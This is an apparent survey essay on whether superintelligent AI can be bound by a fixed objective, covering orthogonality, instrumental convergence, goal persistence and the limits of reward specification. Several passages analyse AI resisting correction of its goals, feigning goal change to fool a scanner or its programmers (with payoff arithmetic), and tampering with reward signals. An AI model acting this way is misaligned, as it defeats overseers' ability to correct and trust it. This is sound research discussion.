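# Can a superintelligent system be bound by a fixed objective? The objections and the replies

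## What it means for a superintelligent machine to have a fixed objective

The misspecified-objective worry is that a very capable machine will pursue an objective that leaves out or distorts what people wanted. It is one of the older arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. The argument supposes that people build a machine that plans far better than they do and give it a slightly wrong objective. The machine achieves that objective, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, nobody can correct it.

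The machine is usually a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A chess computer does not qualify because it excels in only one field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates the worry that designers will mis-specify their objectives like the sorcerer's apprentice, but leaves open whether a superintelligence's goals would really conflict with human ones.

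Critics have raised several kinds of objection to the argument, and Francis Heylighen (2026) raises nearly all of them in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He holds that nobody can write human values down as a formula, and that an intelligence cut off from values could not cope with the real world. These objections target different parts of the argument, which are hard to tell apart because the phrase "fixed objective" combines at least four assumptions.

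### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes the "standard model" his field has used to build machines since its beginnings, in which people define the objective and the machine works to achieve it. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and corporations. It is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives.

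Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who thought that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld took uncertainty into account, arguing that we should act to get the best average outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli then proposed averaging an inner quantity, which he called utility, instead of money. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down conditions on rational preference. One is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. They showed that any agent meeting the conditions can be viewed as maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

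Suppose a household robot has a utility function that assigns 10 to any outcome in which its owner has coffee and 0 to any other outcome. The short route through the living room works nine times in ten, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The long route works eight times in ten, so its expected utility is 8, and the robot takes the short route. If the short route also means knocking over a vase, its expected utility is still 9, because the function has no term for vases. The robot has calculated correctly, and a much better planner with the same function would have no more reason to spare the vase.

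In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, designers write a reward function that scores the system's behaviour during training. They rarely write out a utility function for every state of the world. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses backgammon to show why this is convenient. The reward is zero for every move until the game ends, then a number between −192 and +192, which takes one line to state. The utility of a position halfway through the game is very complicated because it averages over all the dice rolls still to come, but the designer never has to write it down.

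But the trained system may not end up pursuing the score itself. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired a goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Russell's complaint about the standard model is that it works only where someone can state the whole objective. On a chessboard that is easy. Outside the laboratory he sees very little chance of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which typically aim at clicks. He argues that such algorithms will learn to change people so that their clicking becomes more predictable, and he suggests, more tentatively, that this may be feeding polarisation. None of it requires the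 machine to be conscious or to come up with goals of its own. A very competent machine and people who are bad at stating their preferences are enough, on his account, for catastrophe. (His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want.)

### Midas and the paperclips

Popular versions of the argument rely mostly on two stories. The stories originally made different points, but people often tell them as if they made the same one.

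In an interview with Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Russell says of a machine with the wrong objective, "It's the old King Midas problem." In the legend, Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food and family turned to gold too. Whoever granted the wish was competent and obedient, and the error was entirely in the wording. Russell adds that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure about the food, the drink and the relatives, and suggested a magic word instead.

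The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point before Russell. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." He gives the example of a machine that plays war games by rules of victory that do not match what the country wants. It may well find a policy that wins on points but leads to the country's destruction. Heylighen disagrees with the wider argument, but he also retells the Midas legend and accepts that badly specified criteria are a real problem in AI.

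The paperclip maximiser is Bostrom's example, and it appears twice in his 2003 paper. He first uses it to illustrate the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Here Bostrom is describing a kind of mind that could exist, not the result of a badly worded goal. Later, when he lists the risks, he presents the example as something that could follow from a big mistake by well-meaning programmers, with the machine turning first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

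The Midas story is about how hard it is to say what one wants, whereas the paperclip story was first used to illustrate how strange a capable mind could be. Paperclips suit that purpose. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a short account of the thought experiment, calls the goal a useful example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carry no emotional charge. Heylighen, however, introduces the paperclip machine as an application of the Midas theme to AI, and many readers will have met it that way.

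One of Russell's own examples, which Thorstad quotes, is about cancer. Someone asks a superintelligent system to find a cure as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Almost everybody shares the goal of curing cancer, so the problem is the same as in the Midas story, where the request left out a condition too obvious for anyone to mention.

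### Final goals, instrumental goals and two theses

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For Russell's coffee-fetching robot, getting the coffee is the final goal. Staying on is an instrumental goal, because the robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) contains the standard statement of how goals relate to intelligence. Its orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a machine could plan better than any human being and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

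Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers prefer. He illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom is willing to grant it, because the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, the thesis could survive the discovery of objective moral facts, provided that an agent could plan superbly without grasping them or without being moved by them. Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

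The thesis is a claim about which pairings of mind and goal are possible, not how likely they are. It would remain true even if every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind. Bostrom says in a footnote that most pairings are logically possible, but that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would not necessarily be easy in practice. Showing that a pairing is likely requires another premise. Bostrom thinks it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, but a critic could reject that premise and still accept the thesis.

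Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, preservation of the agent's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that only calculates pi and a machine that only makes paperclips could both use more energy. Even a modest goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do.

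Thorstad separates several claims within this one. Even if certain means would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

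Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against assuming that a superintelligence would be wise or benevolent, and the convergence thesis to argue against assuming that one with a harmless-looking goal would leave people alone. His pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for as long as that yields more digits, but it would stop as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

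### Four claims in one phrase

A critic who denies that a superintelligent system can be "bound by a fixed objective" may be denying any of four things.

One is *specification*, the idea that people can write the objective down. On a weak reading, this means people can give a machine some definite objective, good or bad, which it will then pursue; on a strong reading, it means they can give it the right one. Russell's argument uses the weak reading and denies the strong one, since he fears that the objective people write down will be wrong. Thorstad also questions whether a future superintelligence would need to receive its goals as simple hard-coded instructions.

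*Possibility* is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any goal can go with high intelligence. Heylighen denies that it applies to real-world intelligence. He appeals to the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant without examining every possible consequence. In his view, values direct attention to what is relevant, so a system whose intelligence was separate from its values would have too many possibilities to consider.

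A further claim, *persistence*, is that the agent will keep its goal. Bostrom argues that an agent would serve its final goal badly by changing it. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this the finality argument.

The last and most easily overlooked claim, *structure*, is that a capable agent has one overriding goal. Bostrom stated this as a condition in 2003, writing that his reasoning about a superintelligence's loyalty to its top goal applies if it has a definite goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. He allowed that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might have no top goal. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not establish the claim by itself, since it covers only agents that meet its conditions. Thorstad notes that many arguments in this area assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them.

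Each of these claims can be false independently of the others. The key-collecting agent had a goal that nobody wrote down. A machine could also receive a clear objective and later drop it, or hold a dozen goals permanently, with none taking priority over the rest. The main objections challenge different claims, as follows.

| Objection | Claim it attacks |
|---|---|
| Human behaviour and human values are too complex to write down as objectives | Specification |
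| A machine that understood what people meant would do what they meant | Specification, possibility |
| Intelligence cannot work in the real world apart from values (Heylighen) | Possibility |
| A mind that learned and reflected enough would revise its final goal | Persistence |
| A single overriding goal would make an agent too rigid to be intelligent | Structure |
| A highly capable agent may have many goals, or none that one utility function captures | Structure |

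## Why an agent with a final goal would keep it

The case for persistence, the claim that a capable agent will keep its final goal, starts from the observation that changing a goal is itself an action. An agent that can rewrite its own program will sometimes be able to take that action. It will evaluate the change like any other action, by its expected consequences.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions. In a lecture on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a book-loving agent that starts burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent would then work against its old goal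 rather than just neglect it.

*Preference stability*, a short text on the forum LessWrong, tells a similar story, usually credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, and he does not want people to die. He might be quite happy with the results after taking the pill, but he has to decide beforehand, while he still objects to killing.

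Bostrom limits the argument to final goals. An agent will routinely drop instrumental goals as it learns more about how to achieve its final one. He also thinks that for software, keeping the final goal is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to care whether any one copy keeps running, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

### Both options under the present goal

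Let U be the utility function the agent has now, and V the one it might adopt. The agent scores its options by U, because that is what having U amounts to. A successor with V would choose by V, and unless the two functions happen to recommend the same actions, it would do worse by U. So the agent keeps U as long as

E[U | keep U] > E[U | adopt V],

where E stands for the expected value. Both sides measure U. The quantity E[V | adopt V], which is how well the successor would do by its own lights, does not come into it.

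Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips expects to get 1,000 of them if it keeps its goal and 50 if it switches to caring about staples. It will keep its goal. After the switch it might make 5,000 staples and value them highly, but the agent making the decision gives staples no weight. It compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the old goal will probably lead to more. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes the same point using thumbtacks and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose abilities are not confined to one field.

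If a rival can read the agent's goal and will destroy the factory with probability 0.97 unless that goal really changes, keeping the goal is worth 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 paperclips, since a destroyed factory makes nothing. Changing it is still worth 50, so the agent changes its goal because it expects more paperclips that way.

With these figures, the change is worth making if the probability of destruction is above 0.95. If the rival would settle for an agent that cares equally about paperclips and staples, and that would still make 500 paperclips, the threshold falls to 0.5.

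The agent might do better to keep its goal and pretend to have changed it. Miller and colleagues rule this out by imagining a villain with a gun and a "neuroscanner" that reads utility functions, so that only a real change will satisfy him. This works only if the scanner is very accurate. Suppose that pretending has a 3% chance of fooling the rival, and that a failed pretence leaves the agent no worse off than an open refusal. Pretending is then worth 0.03 × 1,000 + 0.97 × 30, or about 59 paperclips, which is more than the agent would get from an honest change.

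### Three ways of valuing the future

The informal argument assumes that the agent foresees what its altered self would do and judges it by the present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically what happens when an agent doesn't do one of these things. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and picks the utility function it will use at the next step, which can be the one it already has. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it rewrite itself in any way at any time.

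Everitt and colleagues use the running example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum, by typing a certain command instead of a move. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and they compare three kinds of agent.

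Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Let each step count for 0.9 times as much as the step before, so that a steady utility of x per step adds up to x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x. Suppose that playing chess properly earns 0.5 per step on average, and that an agent which no longer cares about chess would earn only 0.1 by the old standard. Counting from the next step on, the three agents value their options like this:

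| Agent | Utility function it scores the future by | Whose behaviour it expects | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present or its altered self's | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its altered self's | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, no plan can beat switching to the function that always returns 1, which yields the highest possible total. Its behaviour afterwards is harder to predict. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. Or it might not mind if they shut it down. The paper traces this incentive to building an agent that optimises its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning.

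The ignorant agent judges plans by its present goal, but it predicts the future as though its present self would go on making the decisions. It is therefore indifferent between two plans that differ only in whether it rewrites itself, and it may damage itself by accident. Designers who assume that a machine's actions can affect only the outside world will typically build agents like this.

Only the realistic agent protects its goal. The main theorem is that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it actually becomes will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, provided the new version does just as well by the original goal. The guarantee covers only the course of events the agent actually brings about, and the proof assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do.

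Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that the agent still makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties. They also point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents, so it does not distinguish an agent that protects its goal from one that has no reason to change it.

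Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by the original goal, because they define such agents as maximising that goal with correct foresight. The results for hedonistic and ignorant agents seem more informative, because they show that intelligence alone does not make an agent keep its goal. A hedonistic agent could be a brilliant planner and would still abandon its goal at the first opportunity.

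A defender of persistence could reply that the hedonistic agent never had the goal its designers thought they had given it. In the view of Miller and colleagues, a machine that tampers with its internal meter of success had a high reading on that meter as its final goal all along. Omohundro draws the same distinction with a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its utility function is to maximize the count, it can skip the chess and increase the count, but it has no reason to do so if the function refers to games won in the world. This reply saves the principle that agents keep their final goals, but the goal that lasts may be one that nobody meant to install.

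A realistic agent can still fail to do what its designers want. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the agent feeds into it, so the chess player might keep its goal and tamper with the chess program until it reports wins. Everitt and colleagues also expect the agent to resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in the original function. Some designers hope to avoid this problem by building an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value, but a realistic agent of that kind would want to make itself stop learning. The worry about misspecified objectives therefore depends heavily on goal persistence, because an agent's reasons for keeping a good goal apply equally to a mistaken one.

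### When changing serves the goal

The example of the rival with the scanner does not contradict the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues assume that how the agent rewrites itself does not affect what it observes next. A rival who reads the agent's goal and reacts to it violates that assumption.

Omohundro noted exceptions from the start. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expected never to need that part. It might also add a taste for revenge and let its opponents see it. Taking revenge uses resources, but opponents who know that the agent wants it may decide not to attack. Bostrom's list is similar, and he adds that other agents may have preferences about what goals an agent has, which gives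 the agent a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

Miller and colleagues base their whole paper on cases of this sort. They argue that an agent will usually have reason to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what that function is. In one case, a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice can foresee that the machine will gain nothing by giving her the reward once she has done so, so she treats it badly. If the machine could make itself dislike breaking promises, and Alice could see that it had, she would believe the promise and both would be better off. In another case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get its $80, unless the other has done the same.

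They present these cases as counterexamples only to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Smarter agents understand bargaining and threats better, so in a world full of other powerful agents, an agent's eventual goal will depend partly on its intelligence. This is compatible with the weak form, which holds only that more or less any such pairing can exist in some environment. For example, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could still exist where no other agent was strong enough to matter.

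How much an agent would change its goal depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than anyone around it to keep its goal, because it has no need to please others. If a few others are strong enough to matter, it will probably make some changes. In the extreme case, many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind means death. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, the group's January 2020 preprint, argues that unless such machines coordinate, each will have to give up nearly all of its original goal in favour of whatever best influences its neighbours. The published version is a little more cautious, saying that this will happen "under certain plausible conditions".

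A series of goal changes can also go badly wrong even though each one is rational when the agent makes it. In a story from the paper, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 300 paperclips and 300 thumbtacks, and surrender would leave no paperclips and 1,000 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war scores 300 and surrender scores 500, so both allies surrender, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants paperclips gone. It could have prevented this at the first change by also giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original goal.

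In each of these cases the agent still judges the change by the goal it has at the time. Miller and colleagues themselves say that a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. Their examples therefore show only that an agent's current goal can sometimes favour a change.

They matter least for a machine that nobody can correct any longer, which is the kind the misspecified-objective worry is about. But such a machine may first pass through a period when people could still switch it off. In the paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human-level intelligence gives its programmers' desires the same weight as paperclips because it fears that they will turn it off. By the time it can overpower humanity, it no longer wants to. This hopeful outcome depends on the programmers being hard to fool, since the machine first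 considers pretending and decides against it only because it would probably get caught. Miller and colleagues state that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

### Mistakes and shortcuts

An agent could also lose its goal without any good reason for the change. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary on an article by Totschnig, the computer scientist Louise Dennis argues that the finality argument holds only for a perfect reasoner. No agent can have a perfect model of reality, because the model would have to be as complex as reality. An agent might therefore avoid every action that it believed would change its utility function and still take one that did.

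The risk could add up over many self-modifications. If each carried an independent 1% chance of accidentally altering the goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 of them. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to recognize this danger and study themselves closely before changing anything. This care would lower the risk but, on Dennis's account, could not eliminate it.

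An agent whose goal changed by accident would not necessarily change it back. A paperclip maximiser that came to care about staples by mistake would then judge its options in terms of staples, so it would have the same reason to refuse a return to paperclips that it once had to refuse staples.

Dennis also thinks an agent might sometimes change its utility function on purpose, because real systems rarely look for the best action. An agent short of time or memory may take the first option that is good enough. Another may prefer a safe, modest result to a risky one with a higher average. In some branches of AI, a goal is a condition the system either meets or doesn't, so the aim would be to make enough paperclips rather than as many as possible. Suppose 900 paperclips are enough, and the first adequate plan yields 920 but leaves the agent indifferent to paperclips afterwards. An agent with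 that goal could accept the plan knowing its side effect, while a strict maximiser that expected 1,000 from keeping its goal would refuse.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how close a superintelligence would come to strict maximising. Dennis claims only that an agent has no guarantee of keeping its goals, not that they would change often. A defender could answer that better planners make fewer mistakes. But a better planner may also rewrite itself more often and more deeply, so it is hard to say whether accidents would become rarer overall.

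### What the comparison takes for granted

In a more recent objection, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals as a means of achieving them. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so on their view abandoning it is not a failure to take the means to one of its goals.

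A commenter on LessWrong objected that this looks like a dispute over words. In the commenter's view, the agents to fear are those that want something in the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder, whatever we call that kind of wanting. Gandhi does decide about the pill while he still cares about the people he would kill after taking it, so taking it would be a bad move by his current standard. If an agent scores each available action by its present goal, it will refuse the pill whether or not rationality requires it to. But then the agent refuses because of how it in particular chooses, and a general appeal to rationality cannot show that an agent chooses that way.

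The finality argument applies only to an agent that already has a definite final goal and scores everything by it, including changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues give their model agent a utility function from the start, and the paperclip example likewise begins with an agent that counts only paperclips. Without a definite utility function, the agent could not compare keeping its goal with changing it. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. For example, someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Omohundro expects that a self-improving machine would clear up any such vagueness, since it would want its later versions to serve its present goals and so would need to state them clearly. That still assumes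 the machine has goals to state. The finality argument therefore does not answer Totschnig, who denies that an agent able to understand its goal would stay bound by it, or other critics, who doubt that a capable agent needs a single final goal at all.

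## Whether human behaviour can be written down as explicit objectives

Some critics doubt that anyone could write down a goal that matches what people want. This problem, called specification, arises before the question of whether a system would keep its goal. The objection began in the early days of computing as a doubt about rules.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered a series of objections to the idea that machines could think. One of them, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, starts from the claim that nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every conceivable situation. Turing agreed with that claim. For example, a driver who has a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one needs another rule if a fault makes both lights come on together. Stopping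 may seem safest, but that decision could cause further problems later.

Turing rejected the argument that people cannot be machines because they lack a complete set of rules of conduct. He distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can know and follow, like stopping at a red light, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature that apply to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak." Someone could lack a complete set of rules and still obey a complete set of laws, and failing to find the laws would not show that there were none. To illustrate this, Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried.

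The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later raised a similar objection to the AI programs of his day, which mostly manipulated symbols step by step. He argued that human expertise depends mainly on fast, intuitive judgement, and that formal rules would never capture it. AI research has since moved largely from hand-written symbolic rules to neural networks, which learn from examples. This supports Dreyfus on the limits of rules, but it also supports Turing, because a neural network can learn a skill that nobody knows how to state as rules and still run on an ordinary computer.

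The same distinction matters for objectives. Something in people's brains may determine what they would choose even if they cannot say what they are after. But to write an objective, a designer needs an explicit statement of what they are after.

### The complexity of value

Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about cannot be reduced to a short, explicit description. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) defends it with a story about an unstoppable genie. In fifty years, the genie will enforce whatever moral principles people give it, exactly as worded, throughout the universe. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill space with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience forever. If the principle is to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If the principle is to satisfy human desires,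 it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that desire is easier to satisfy.

The genie story relies on intuition, so Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence from psychology. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs first. Very few of the men noticed. Those who missed the swap readily explained a choice they had not made, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn. A quick choice between two strangers' faces is very different from a person's deepest values, but the experiment shows that people can be confidently wrong about their own reasons. A designer who simply asked people what they wanted would sometimes get similarly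 mistaken answers.

Heylighen makes the case with an ordinary purchase. A buyer may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability, how much room the product takes up and whether the seller deserves support, and the list grows the longer one thinks about it. Even with just 24 criteria, the buyer would have to put a number on something like elegance, then decide how much each criterion counts and whether adding the scores makes sense.

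The weights can decide the outcome. Suppose one kettle scores 5 for sustainability and 9 for safety, and another scores 7 and 5. If sustainability counts one and a half times as much as safety, the first kettle wins by 16.5 to 15.5. If it counts three times as much, the second wins by 26 to 24. Few buyers could say which weighting matches their own priorities. Heylighen accepts that software can do such sums when there are few options and engineers can measure things like cost and weight, but he thinks the results are rarely better than an experienced person's judgement. He also argues that most values are implicit, meaning people rely on them unknowingly and so could not list them for a programmer.

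This is good evidence that buyers do not know their own weights. They may still have them, since, as Turing replied, failing to find a formula does not show that there isn't one. In his frame-problem argument, Heylighen makes the stronger claim that a complete utility function is physically impossible to compute, because the real world has too many possible outcomes to evaluate. But stating a criterion is easier than working out its value in every case, as Russell's backgammon example shows.

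### Tasks that no simple reward fits

Another obstacle, besides complexity, is that the usual kind of reward function cannot express every task a designer might have in mind, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, using only rewards. Bob will do whatever earns the highest total, with later rewards counting for less.

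The usual kind of reward function is *Markov*, which means that the reward depends only on the present state and action, and perhaps on the state that comes next. It cannot depend on anything that happened earlier. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Abel and colleagues consider three things Alice might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
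- a ranking of policies, which can leave some of them tied or uncompared;
- a ranking of particular sequences of states and actions, so that Alice can care about how Bob reaches a goal as well as whether he does.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the maximum total reward and every other policy earns less. For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues found examples that no Markov reward function can express.

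A small case shows why. An agent visits two states, A and B, in turn, whatever it does. In each state it can choose left or right. Alice will accept left in both states or right in both, but she will not accept a mixture. Here is what the four policies earn from one visit to each state under three reward functions she might try:

| Reward function | Left in both | Right in both | Left in A, right in B | Right in A, left in B |
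|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for left, 0 for right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for either action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 for left in A or right in B, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In every row, the two permitted policies together earn exactly as much as the two forbidden ones. This holds for any Markov reward function, because each pair of policies uses every action in every state once. Let L and R stand for the rewards for left and right. Then

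(L in A + L in B) + (R in A + R in B) = (L in A + R in B) + (R in A + L in B).

If both permitted policies earn the maximum, M, the two forbidden policies must earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Each action is therefore optimal in each state, and the agent loses nothing by mixing the two permitted patterns. Discounting later rewards does not change this, because it shrinks the rewards in state B by the same factor under every policy.

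Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which acceptable policies can earn different amounts of reward as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. This would help if Alice objected only to the policy of choosing right in both states, since she could give more reward for left. It does not help here, because if both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the two sides of the equation could not be equal.

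People often want this sort of consistency, even though the task may look artificial. A football referee can be strict or lenient, for instance, but should treat both teams the same way. Scoring each decision separately can't capture that, because whether a decision is consistent depends on how the referee treated the other team.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a set of policies can be the full set of best policies under some Markov reward function. There must be a list of allowed actions for each state, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to these lists and no others. A Markov reward can therefore express even a very long list of dos and don'ts, provided that each entry concerns one state. It cannot express a rule as short as "always go in the same direction", because the direction allowed in one state depends on the direction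 taken in others. This limit is therefore different from the complexity of value, since how complicated a goal is does not determine whether a Markov reward can express it.

To see how often a task has no suitable reward function, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Human wishes are not random sets of policies, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a real designer would face this problem, but the results suggest that it is not a rare exception.

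Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having a single one that works in all of them. The designer would therefore need to know where the agent was going to operate. This seems a serious limitation for anyone hoping to write an objective for a machine that will act in the world at large.

### When the objective restates the behaviour

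Alice can solve the left-or-right problem by letting the reward depend on history. If she gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action, both permitted policies receive 1 at every step after the first, and both mixtures receive nothing. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including several that go beyond Markov reward. But none is an obvious best choice, since several can each express a task that the others cannot.

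Letting the reward depend on history also makes the objective much harder to write and to learn from. After 20 choices between left and right, there are 1,048,576 possible histories. Alice's rule covers them all in a few words, but only because she could already say "keep doing the same thing", and her reward function puts that instruction into numbers. Where she has no such summary, she can still give a reward of 1 for whatever the desired behaviour would do next and 0 for anything else. This works for any behaviour, but writing the objective then takes as much knowledge as describing the behaviour in full.

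Something similar can happen with Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues tested an agent on a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where it had a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They wanted the agent to learn either of two extremely cautious policies, which choose only safe moves beside the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. On average over 50 runs, the agent learned a policy slightly different from both under the usual reward, but matched one of them under a specially designed reward. The algorithm that designed this reward had to be given the two acceptable policies. So although it can save the agent a lot of learning, it cannot help a designer who does not yet know how she wants the agent to behave.

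### Wanting one thing and planning badly

If people cannot state their objectives, a machine might work them out through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough, because what people do depends both on what they want and on how well they plan.

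They represent a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is then p(R). Even a machine that can predict the person's every action has only this policy to work from, and many different pairs of p and R would produce it.

Suppose a beginner loses a game of chess to a strong player. All of these explanations fit every move:

| What the beginner wants | How the beginner plans |
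|---|---|
| To win | With ordinary beginner's skill |
| To lose | By choosing the moves a beginner would choose in order to win |
| To make exactly the moves that she made | Perfectly, one move at a time |
| To avoid exactly the moves that she made | As badly as possible, one move at a time |
| Nothing | By making these moves regardless of what she wants |

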